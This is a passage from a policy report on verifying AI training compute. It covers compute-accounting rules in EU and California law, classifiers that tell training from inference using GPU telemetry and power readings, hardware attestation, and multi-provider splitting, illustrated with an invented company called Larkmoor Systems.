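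The EU counts every operation equally, regardless of bit length. A developer that switched to shorter numbers could therefore report a larger total after using the same chips for the same time. TPP largely avoids this problem, but it measures capacity, and nobody has written a training threshold in TPP units.

In practice, the effect may be smaller than the peak speeds suggest. NVIDIA trained one model on 6,144 GB200s using a mix of 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. When the team switched to only 16-bit numbers to look for faults, the chips did roughly as many operations per second as before.

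### The developer's own calculation

A developer can estimate the total without looking at the chips at all. For a standard language model, the formula is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable values, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it is trained on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the factor of 6. For every token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four. Running a finished model needs only the first two.

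Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) counts only the active ones. It adds a term for the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

Suppose Larkmoor's main job ran for 80 days at 41% of peak. The provider would calculate about 10^25 operations, which is the EU's threshold. Larkmoor replies that it trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3 × 10^24. Both companies could be honest, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later, which can add a third to the work. The chips' readings include this repeated work, but the developer's formula leaves it out. Without the repeated work, the provider's figure would be 7.5 × 10^24, and two weeks of abandoned training could explain the remaining difference.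 Pedersen and colleagues found a real case in which a developer's software reported 26% utilisation and the chips' readings gave 34%. Counting the repeated work raised the developer's figure to 33%.

Developers also make mistakes. Software reported 54% utilisation for one job on 288 GPUs, which would have made the job one of the most efficient in NVIDIA's fleet, but the chips' readings gave 26%. The software had assumed that parts of the model were four times as wide as they were, and counted about three times too many operations.

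The two methods use different evidence, so a large disagreement between them is informative, even if a small one is not. If Larkmoor had declared 10^24 operations, there would have been a tenfold gap. Repeated calculations could not explain a gap that large, though a long series of experiments might.

### What the European Commission lets developers leave out

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate computation from either their hardware use or the model's design. The hardware method multiplies the same four numbers a cloud company would use. In one example, 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 50% utilisation give 6.5 × 10^23 operations. For some large models, the design method can use the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens.

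The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training ends. It expects them to document their assumptions and method.

The fourth number in the hardware method is called "GPU utilisation", which is also the usual name for the busy-time reading. The example's 50% suggests that the European Commission means the share of peak speed, but the annex on calculating training computation isn't explicit about this.

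The Commission's general rule is that developers count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps 10, it must count the work of generating all 100. But the total need not include:

- research that helped only by teaching the staff something, such as a more efficient training method
- failed experiments in making synthetic data, if the developer discards the results
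- safety tests and other evaluations
- the training of a teacher model used in distillation
- calculations repeated to save memory.

All of this work may run on the same rented chips and appear on the same bill. The annex also doesn't mention training that a developer loses when a machine fails and the job restarts from an earlier point. So a provider's total for a customer can be far above the figure the customer correctly reports, especially if most of the customer's research computing goes to experiments, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did in 2024. CSET notes that developers usually leave earlier runs out of the training figures they publish.

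The annex does not require a cloud company to confirm a developer's figure, but the EU's AI Office can now question developers directly. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If a developer's estimate fell just below 10^25, its bills and job records would be obvious records to request.

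### Why a log needs both the rate and the total

Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate both how fast a customer can compute and how much it has computed so far. The total alone can miss a customer that trains a model partly with one provider and then moves to another. For example, a developer that rents 38,000 H100s for 30 days at 34% utilisation does about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of California's threshold. At that rate, it would reach the threshold in about 90 days, which gives the provider a reason to ask where the work will continue.

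A rate alone can miss a slow project. Larkmoor's main job, for example, would reach 10^26 operations if it ran for about two years.

Ordinary bills don't always show both how many chips a customer used and for how long. A monthly invoice for 720,000 GPU-hours could mean 1,000 chips for 30 days or 30,000 chips for one day. To tell these apart later, the provider has to keep a record of the number of chips and the start and end times of each rental.

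## Can records show what the GPUs were used for?

A bill for ten million GPU-hours puts an upper limit on how much a customer computed, but it doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model, ran thousands of small experiments or answered users' questions. Rules about training runs depend on this distinction. Heim and colleagues suggest checking customers' declarations by working out what kind of job ran, which they call "workload classification". Researchers can now tell ordinary training from ordinary inference quite accurately. Classification is less reliable at finding a few undeclared runs among thousands of innocent jobs, and at identifying newer kinds of training that consist mostly of inference.

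### Why training and inference leave different traces

Inference requires only a forward pass, in which the chips run data through the model to get an output. Training uses the same forward pass and adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training on a page of text takes roughly three times as much energy as running inference on it.

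During a large training run, the power use of the whole cluster also rises and falls in a regular cycle, because the chips repeat the same steps together and each has to wait for the slowest. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about one second, with power falling by roughly 30% while the chips exchange results.

A service that answers users has no such common rhythm. Processing a question takes a short burst of heavy calculation. Generating the answer takes longer and depends more on memory speed, because the model produces one token at a time. Requests arrive irregularly, and the software keeps adding new ones to the batch being processed and removing finished ones.

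A single measurement of how hard a chip is working isn't enough to distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 difficult cases on an H100, none of them training, and measured how much calculation the chip did for each piece of data it fetched from memory. In 101 cases, or 35%, the result was in the range typical of training. Software that classifies jobs therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

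### The MIT Supercloud results

Much of the early evidence comes from one computing centre. In *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) released monitoring records from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) then invited researchers to work out which of 26 model designs each of 3,430 labelled jobs was running, using a minute of GPU readings from those records, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their best classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, was right 93% of the time with a minute from the middle of the job. With the first minute, the best result was 83%, probably because loading data looks much the same for every model.

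Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the accuracy to just over 95% by summarising readings from the whole job. Their test may have been easier than it sounds, because many jobs used several GPUs and the researchers seem to have divided the GPUs' readings at random between practice and test examples. The classifier could then have practised on readings from one GPU and been tested on readings from another in the same job.

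Every labelled job in the MIT experiments was a training job, so this 95% measures only how well the classifiers told one model design from another. The figure has since become standard in writing about AI governance, and Ansari cites it as accuracy "in identifying AI training", which the experiments did not test.

Heim and colleagues also cite it, but they doubt that such results would hold in a commercial data centre. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware and with more uniform software and data than real customers use. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator.

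### Telling training from inference

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a direct test. They used nine readings that NVIDIA's standard monitoring software provides:

- how busy the chip and its memory are (two readings)
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory (two readings)
- data traffic into and out of the chip (two readings).

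The software took each reading once a second, without noticeably slowing the job or looking at the customer's code, data or weights. Rahman and Tajdari contrast this with a method that uses much more detailed measurements and makes a job take at least 13 times as long.

Researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

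The classifier divides the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 features of each, such as average power, how fast memory fills up and whether the power use repeats regularly. The version meant for practical use first decides whether the chip is doing AI work and, if it is, then decides whether that work is training. For the second decision it ignores absolute levels of power and memory and looks only at patterns, so that it doesn't just learn how particular chips behave.

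| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All windows | 98.2% classified correctly |
| Training windows | 98.9% caught |
| Other windows | 3.06% wrongly flagged as training |
| Ordinary jobs of a kind missing from the practice examples | 97.6% classified correctly, on average |
| A GPU model missing from the practice examples | At least 99.4% classified correctly |
| Disguised training of an unfamiliar kind | 95.2% caught, on average |
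| Disguised training in the hardest round | 43–87% caught |

The first three results cover the whole collection, including 421 runs of disguised training. In the hardest round, the classifier missed more than half of one kind of disguised run. But it caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs, the case more relevant to large models. These early figures are valuable because Ansari had noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

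The result for unfamiliar GPU models is also useful, because a cloud company will often install new chips before anyone has collected labelled examples from them. However, the result depends on training the classifiers on varied hardware. Classifiers trained on only one consumer GPU often had less than 50% accuracy on data-centre chips. The test also varied the hardware more than the jobs, since the researchers ran many of the same programs on several GPU models.

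The experiments were much smaller than frontier training. No run used more than eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain recognisable on larger clusters because the chips have to communicate so much. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it. They also ran all the jobs themselves, which is the weakness Heim and colleagues saw in earlier research, and didn't include a service with many simultaneous users. All the chips were NVIDIA's, so the results may not apply to Google's TPUs or Amazon's AI chips. The accuracy figures are also valid only if nobody has altered the readings, and Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs keep no tamper-evident record of their use.

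Rahman works at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty that would ban large training runs. The treaty would be easier to enforce if this kind of monitoring worked, which is a reason for others to repeat the study. They can do so because the authors have released the code for their workloads. But MIRI's earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), judged that a state could easily fool many methods based on general chip readings.

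Other researchers have begun to produce independent evidence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using an external probe on the power supply of one H200. Their inference jobs processed text without generating any, so the test left out most of what a chatbot does. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) is a public collection of GPU power readings from fine-tuning and inference on several families of language models. Researchers could use it to test a classifier on jobs its designers didn't run, although the fine-tuning jobs are small.

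### A hundred training runs among 10,000 jobs

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a cloud company hosts 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are undeclared training runs and the other 9,900 involve no training. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would catch about 99 of the 100 runs. It would also flag 3.06% of the 9,900 other jobs, or about 303. About a quarter of the 402 alarms would be correct.

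The proportion depends heavily on how common undeclared training is:

| Undeclared training runs among 10,000 jobs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |

In the study, 97.4% of the windows the classifier flagged really were training. But about six in ten of the runs were training, and undeclared training is presumably much rarer among a cloud company's customers.

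If the company automatically reported every alarm, the regulator would receive 303 reports about innocent customers and 99 about undeclared training, with no way to tell them apart. If the company first asked customers for an explanation, a few emails might be enough to resolve a false alarm. Suppose it cleared 95% of the innocent customers this way and none of the others. It would then send the regulator about 114 reports, 99 of them correct. In practice, some customers with something to hide would probably give a convincing false explanation and go unreported. But the example supports Heim and colleagues' proposal to have people follow up on doubtful cases before anyone reports them.

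Rahman and Tajdari's rates are for 30-second windows, and the rates for whole jobs could be quite different. A 30-day job has 86,400 windows. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of them, one innocent customer would set off more than 2,600 alarms. A sensible provider would flag a job only if it looked like training for, say, most of a day.

Such a rule would clear almost every innocent job if the errors were scattered at random, but they are more likely to be concentrated in certain kinds of work. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inference might have a rhythm like training's when servers only read prompts under a steady load, or when they run large batches of model evaluations. A customer that ran such a job all day could be flagged all day. The false-positive rate for whole jobs could therefore be far below 3% or fairly close to it, and the study doesn't give a figure.

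The provider would also have fewer false alarms to investigate if it checked only its largest customers. Among 50 innocent customers with enough chips to train a frontier model, a 3.06% false-positive rate would produce one or two false alarms. The provider could investigate those thoroughly, using its bills, its network records and the customers' explanations.

The classifier gives each window a probability of being training, so a provider can also adjust how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs. A cloud company would probably prefer fewer false alarms, even if it missed more runs, to avoid annoying its customers. If providers run the checks, the regulator may therefore need to set the threshold itself.

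### Reinforcement learning mixes the two

The distinction between training and inference is less useful for reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a good deal of model development. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides each training step into three phases. The model first writes answers to a set of problems, which is inference. Another program or model then scores the answers. The chips run a backward pass and update the weights only in the last phase.

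Writing the answers often takes most of the time. In *History Rhymes* (2025), writing took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 tokens or more. The share can be much lower. In a test in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), it was 49% with ordinary answers and 58% with longer ones.

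*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes the development of a Cantonese language model. In the main reinforcement-learning stage of the larger version, a typical step took 889 seconds, of which the model spent 770 writing answers. A classifier reading 30-second windows would probably label about 26 windows as inference and the next four as something else. A rule that flagged jobs only when most windows looked like training would miss this one. Yet the main reinforcement-learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all the developers' other training of the model.

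Some developers use separate machines for the two kinds of work. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes a system in which one service generates the model's responses and another part trains on the results. The chips that generate responses never do a backward pass, so a classifier would correctly label each of them "inference", even though they are helping to train a model. If Larkmoor Systems, the invented customer in the sample log entry, used 85% of its 3,584 chips to generate responses and the rest to train on them, its records would show about 3,046 chips doing inference and 538 doing training.

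This could lead a provider to badly underestimate how much computing a training run used. California counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, but a provider that counted only the chips labelled as training would leave out most of Larkmoor's reinforcement learning.

Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their workloads, so their 98.2% result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle it. A provider might find other clues by looking at the whole cluster. In reinforcement learning, the machines that generate answers need new weights after each update, and they send their answers to a scoring program instead of to the public. Regular transfers of weights and a lack of internet traffic could therefore reveal such a job, though none of these studies tests this.

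*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that governments have focused on training because "for a time, training compute was where capability was made". Developers now also use inference to write synthetic training data and to run the teacher models used in distillation, so an "inference" label is weak evidence that a customer isn't developing a new model. A provider would be safer counting all the chips a customer is using and asking about any large cluster, however the classifier labels it. A rule based on a company's total computing would largely avoid the need to tell training from inference.

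### Purpose, data and danger

Even a correct "training" label could mean that a developer is testing an idea, adapting an existing model or carrying out the final run for a new one. Heim and colleagues expect scale to help separate these activities. But a provider can't tell from a single chip's readings whether the chip belongs to a job with 50,000 chips or to one of 50 experiments with 1,000 chips each. To find out, the provider needs job-scheduling records or measurements of the traffic between machines.

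The readings also can't show what a model is learning. If a developer trained the same model once on novels and once on an equal amount of text about viruses, the chips would do almost the same calculations and draw almost the same power. Telemetry therefore couldn't show whether a model met the biological threshold in Executive Order 14110. It couldn't show whether a model was dangerous either, because that depends on what the model can do and who has access to it.

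Telemetry may reveal more about a model's design than MIRI expected in its 2025 report, which said general chip readings were unlikely to help verify a model's data or architecture. The MIT classifiers recognised designs from such readings with over 90% accuracy. However, they were trained on labelled examples of all 26 designs, which a cloud company wouldn't have for a competitor's secret model. Still, the result is a reason to treat detailed telemetry as commercially sensitive.

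To find out about a model's data or abilities, an official would have to question the developer, inspect its training records or test the model. GPU records could help the official decide which developers to approach and how much computing each one needs to account for.

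## Can the records be trusted if the operator has reason to falsify them?

The accuracy figures for classifying jobs assume that the chips' readings are genuine. Whether that is safe depends on who controls the machines.

Suppose Larkmoor Systems, the invented customer in the sample log entry, rents its 4,096 H100s from a cloud company and hides a training run. The cloud company's bills, power readings and network records are still good evidence, because Larkmoor has no access to the systems that hold them. But in a bare-metal rental, Larkmoor's own software reads the chips' counters, so the cloud company should treat those readings as self-reported.

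If Larkmoor owns the data centre, it can edit the job records, and its own software collects the telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such an operator could invent readings or present old ones as new, and that a better classifier wouldn't help because its only data comes from the operator. The same problem arises if a cloud company colludes with its customer or a government orders its companies to lie.

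How much protection the records need depends on what the operator would risk. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of adversary. Attackers at the lowest level spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, which probably describes most large companies under domestic law. Those at the next level spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, like a state secretly breaking a treaty. Those at the highest level don't care who finds out.

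### Signing readings inside the chip

One remedy is to make the log hard to alter. O'Gara and colleagues describe how a chip could vouch for its own readings:

1. A meter in the chip counts something that reflects how much work it does, such as clock cycles.
2. The chip holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves it, and uses the key to calculate a signature for each reading.
3. The verifier, who already has a matching public key, checks the signature. If anyone has changed the reading, the check fails.

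The H100 already signs reports about its own setup in this way. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that each report includes a one-time number, which stops an operator from passing off an old report as a new one.

A valid signature shows which chip a reading came from, but not that the reading was right. If someone has tampered with the meter, the chip will sign a false number. Signatures also don't reveal missing chips. Larkmoor could hand over accurate logs for 3,000 of its 4,096 GPUs, and only a register of its chips would show that the other 1,096 were missing.

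Missing days are easier to deal with. O'Gara and colleagues suggest counters that can only go up and keep their value when the power is off. Two readings a month apart would give the month's total even if the operator had deleted every log in between. Memory that survives a power cut is slow and wears out, so the chip might save its count once an hour and store enough electricity to save it again if the power fails.

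The software that takes the readings needs protection too. With secure boot, a chip starts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. A trusted execution environment, the sealed area used in confidential computing, can run a monitoring program that the machine's owner can't change. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, report that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using such features to sign a record of the code and data that go into a model. An auditor with the full logs can check that the computation ran as claimed. But the developer could run other work without the monitoring program, and the record wouldn't show it.

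Someone with physical access might also open the hardware and copy the key. Tamper-resistant hardware makes this too expensive for some attackers, tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see that someone has tampered with it, and tamper-respondent hardware reacts, for example by erasing the key.

### What exists and what is still a design

| Part | In products | Still a design or under research |
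|---|---|---|
| Signing key | The H100 signs reports on its firmware and configuration | Signed counts of work that a regulator could rely on |
| Counters | Standard on AI chips, but the user can reset them | Meters that the user can't reset |
| Checked software | Secure boot and a trusted execution environment on the H100 | Versions that withstand a hostile owner with physical access |
| Sealed enclosures | Small security devices from IBM and Private Machines | Enclosures that suit AI chips |
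| Separate monitoring processor | A prototype that measures power | A processor that checks and signs claims about jobs |

The signed reports from today's chips are useful, but they cover firmware and settings, not how much the chip has calculated. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) adds that they don't show where the machine is and that the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's keys. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's early version of confidential computing worked on only one server at a time in April 2025, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands.

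The security of these features is also uncertain. Their designers mostly wanted to protect a chip's user from outsiders, but here the user may be the attacker. Monfared and colleagues cite researchers who have broken such protections at low cost. NVIDIA says its system is not meant to stop advanced physical attacks.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which would check the chip's work against a rule and sign the result. Opening the enclosure would erase the signing key. The operator could prove that a job had stayed under a limit without handing over its logs, which would answer some of the objections about trade secrets.

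An enclosure like this is hard to build for an AI chip because it has to let heat out, and because chips in large clusters fail often enough that staff need to replace them. Petrie and Aarne think state-backed attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though they can't estimate the cost per chip. A treaty may not need an enclosure that can withstand these attackers if tampering leaves visible signs.

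The timetable is a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new hardware would replace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers started work on it, which is close to the estimate Ansari cites. Modified network cards would be quicker because operators could add them to existing servers. Software that uses the current security features would be quicker still, and Petrie and Aarne think it might be enough for domestic regulation, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it.

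A rival state would also worry about a secret back door. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which let its agencies listen to encrypted calls, but it never caught on. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to fit three processors, each from a different manufacturer, and accept a result when two agree.

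### Measuring power from outside

The verifier could install its own sensor instead of relying on the operator's readings. An operator can't edit the output of a power meter it doesn't control, though it can still change what the chips do.

Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment on one H200, published in September 2026, used such a sensor to measure the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. They recorded each model during inference and three forms of training. The classifier's 97% accuracy was for models it hadn't been trained on. Its performance fell only slightly when they kept one reading in 256, so a much slower sensor might be enough.

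They then recorded 680 examples of AI training disguised in four ways. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs caught about 30% to 100% of them, depending on the disguise. When they tested it on each disguise after training it on the other three, it caught at least 99% of the examples for three disguises and 48–88% for the hardest. An extra rule they wrote for the hardest disguise raised its detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

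Every recording came from the same chip, which repeated one job in a loop. This method would also need a probe for each GPU, or 4,096 for Larkmoor's cluster, and inspectors on site to guard the probes.

A meter on the cable into the building would be far simpler. Kimpson and colleagues studied this option in October 2026 using simulated power readings. Their program looks for the one-second cycle of a large training run. The cycle speeds up and slows down as machines overheat or networks get congested, so the program tracks it with a technique used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches. A simpler test for a fixed cycle detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs whose cycle varied moderately.

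The program caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a large training run. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the program caught only 33%, so monthly electricity bills would be no use.

At that rate, a data centre would still set off about three false alarms a day, so Kimpson and colleagues combined evidence from successive samples. This reduced false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

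They tried eight general kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the program caught at least 95% of samples at 43 of those settings. The most effective disguise they found hid 73% of five-minute samples, but the combined test caught 87% of those runs within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped the test no matter how long the meter ran. In experiments with a very small model, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

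All these detection rates depend on the simulation. Its model of training power is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the model of inference power and haven't checked it against real traces. On the one real GPU they measured, an A100, the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. They expect a much larger swing when thousands of chips pause together, which is plausible but untested. Equipment that smooths a site's power draw for the grid's benefit could also weaken the signal, and the verifier would then have to put the meter closer to the chips.

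Power readings are less useful for estimating how much computation an operator has hidden. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on hidden computation from a power trace, but Kimpson and colleagues describe this kind of limit as weak against an operator who is trying to cheat. The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared jobs and see how much power they should have used. Baker and colleagues include such reruns among their layers of verification.

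### Checking declared work

A verifier may not need to recognise training if the operator has to declare everything it runs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a program that learns what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. It needs no examples of forbidden work, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise it.

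He recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The permitted activities were generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. On a separate test day, he hid episodes of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes among the permitted inference. The program detected all 188 episodes that he scored, typically within three seconds. It also flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of training in every form he tried, including five kinds of disguise.

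There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for only 28 minutes, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Kimpson calculates that the true rate during text generation could be as high as about six false alarms an hour. The test day included no prompt reading.

The method depends heavily on the reference recordings of permitted work. If they leave something out, the mistake is usually obvious. When Kimpson left out idle time, the program raised an alarm during 99.97% of it. A more dangerous mistake gave no warning in a test where the program had learned only text generation, but Kimpson set its alarm level using recordings that also included idle time. The unfamiliar idle readings pushed it so high that the program raised no false alarms and missed all 188 episodes it was meant to detect. A dishonest operator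 could deliberately spoil the recordings, with similar results.

A monitor that never raises an alarm may therefore be broken. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and spread them over several sessions, since a monitor using a short reference from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Inspectors should also run some training themselves to check that the monitor detects it. The broken monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training samples, so this test would have exposed it. In other cases a faulty monitor still detected ordinary training but missed a disguised run, so the inspectors' tests have to include harder examples.

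An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The approach could suit a treaty that requires operators to declare every job, but it suits an ordinary cloud company much less well, because the company doesn't know in advance what its customers will run. Kimpson also used a single model, with 168 million parameters, for the permitted work, whereas a commercial data centre might need new recordings every time a customer changed its model.

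### Testing a chip with timed problems

In their hardest case, Monfared and colleagues assume the verifier can trust neither the chip nor the server around it. The verifier sends the chip a problem and times the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer arrives late.

Three of the four tests keep the chip busy with calculations: a random search, a long chain of steps that must run in order, and multiplication of large grids of numbers. When a language model ran on the same chip, the chip took longer to return answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

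The fourth test checks the chip's memory. The verifier fills most of it with random data and later, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs the data. On an H100 holding 60 gigabytes of this data, moving it to the server's ordinary memory delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. Larkmoor's training job used 72 of the 80 gigabytes on each GPU, so the job and the test data could not both fit.

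This makes the memory test a promising way to check that chips are idle, such as those in Larkmoor's 64 reserve servers or in a data centre that a treaty has shut down. It is much less useful for chips that are supposed to be working, because it takes up most of their memory. The other three tests leave more memory free but use extra power, and the search and the step-by-step calculation noticeably slowed the language model. None of the four tests shows what else a chip is calculating.

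Monfared and colleagues tried the tests on two types of GPU, the T4 and the H100. They haven't set pass marks or measured how often the tests would wrongly flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. Their method can identify the type of chip that responded but not the individual chip, so a verifier would still need a register and some inspections.

### Comparing the remedies

None of the 2026 studies gives a cost for using its method in a working data centre, so the costs below are rough judgements based on the equipment each remedy needs.

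| Remedy | Cost | Intrusion | Maturity | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's ordinary records | Very low | Low | In use | The provider |
| Signed software records on existing chips | Low | High if auditors read full logs | Early products | The chip maker, and the owner not to attack the hardware |
| Secure meters in sealed enclosures | High, with new chips or parts | Harder repairs, but little data leaves the chip | Design | The designers and manufacturers |
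| Power probe on each GPU | High in a large cluster | Constant access to the servers | Tests on one GPU | Whoever guards the probes |
| Fast power meter for the building | Low | Low | Simulation | Whoever guards the meter |
| Timed problems | Little equipment, but lost memory or speed | Takes over part of the chip | Laboratory tests | Nobody at the site |

Ordinary records are probably enough when a regulator trusts the cloud company and suspects only its customer. A developer with its own data centre needs closer checking. Signed software records and a building meter would be a sensible start, because each could expose errors in the other. If the signed log showed idle chips while the meter showed heavy use, the operator would have to explain the difference. Ansari similarly recommends adapting existing counters for cooperative domestic companies and keeping the sealed designs for international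 agreements. For a hostile state, the sealed hardware isn't ready and the outside sensors have barely been tested beyond the laboratory, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on inspectors and intelligence.

Outside sensors also raise privacy questions. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which power or magnetic readings from chips revealed a model's design and even its weights. A building meter that takes two readings a second would presumably reveal much less than a probe that takes millions. An agreement could also allow only alarms to leave the site and keep the raw readings there under seal.

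### What a trial would have to show

The most urgent experiment is to measure a real cluster's power use from inside and outside at the same time, to see whether the training cycle can still be detected through the building's power supply. Kimpson and colleagues plan to study large-scale training with an external meter but don't yet have the hardware.

The cluster would have to run the jobs that customers run, including chatbots with heavy traffic, bulk testing of models and scientific simulations. It should also run reinforcement learning, which none of the three power experiments included.

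The trial would also have to last long enough to measure false alarms. If a monitor runs for a time without any, the highest rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the time. Three weeks without a false alarm would therefore show that the rate is probably below one a week. If each of Larkmoor's 4,096 GPUs had its own probe, one false alarm a week per probe would add up to about 585 a day across the cluster. To keep the whole cluster to one a day, each probe could raise a false alarm only about once every 11 years. Three days without a false alarm across all 4,096 chips would be enough to show this if the errors were independent, but chips working on the same job would probably set off alarms together.

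Independent testers who know exactly how the system works should try to defeat it. The disguises in Kimpson's November study did not adapt to his program, so the program's near-perfect results may not hold against a determined opponent. The testers could publish their detection rates but share details of the weaknesses only with those who need to fix them.

The system would also have to cope with routine maintenance. Staff replace faulty GPUs, update firmware and move jobs between servers, and any of these might break a chain of signed records or make a reference recording out of date. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms from tamper sensors could disrupt training on thousands of chips. An operator who lost several days of a large run that way would have good reason to want the sensors removed.

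## Can reporting work when a project is spread over several providers?

Even a provider with perfect records knows only how its own machines are used. If a developer rents chips from several cloud companies, each may see a customer well below the reporting threshold, and none of them sees the whole project.

Banks have the same problem. Customers who want to keep a large cash deposit from being reported split it among several banks or over several days, so each bank sees only unremarkable deposits. Investigators call this structuring, and Egan and Heim point out that the US eventually made it a crime in itself.

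The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 put their duties on the developer, which has to count the whole training run wherever it rented the chips. A developer that splits a run across providers and doesn't report it has still broken the law, though the breach is harder to notice. A reporting duty on providers would work more like the bank rule, because a customer could stay below every provider's threshold without breaking any rule. Lawmakers would have to ban splitting runs to avoid the thresholds, as they did with cash.

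### Four small reports and one large project

Suppose Larkmoor Systems, the invented customer in the sample log entry, and two sister companies rent H100s from four providers for the same 90 days. They run the chips at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

| Provider | Name on the account | H100s | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Larkmoor Systems | 12,000 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| B | Larkmoor Systems | 8,000 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
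| C | Larkmoor Research | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| D | Tarn Analytics | 9,000 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| All four | | 39,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Each provider sees less than half of California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the four together are above it.

An official who received all four reports could still miss that the total passes 10^26. The two accounts in the name of Larkmoor Systems add up to 6.2 × 10^25, and adding Larkmoor Research brings the figure to 9.2 × 10^25. To reach the full total, the official would have to discover that Larkmoor's parent also owns Tarn Analytics.

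Even then, the total doesn't prove that Larkmoor trained a model of that size. It may have run a chatbot on two of the clusters and small experiments on the others. The total would be enough to apply a rule about a company's overall computing, but to apply a rule about single training runs, the official would have to ask what the clusters were used for.

### Honest spreading and new training methods

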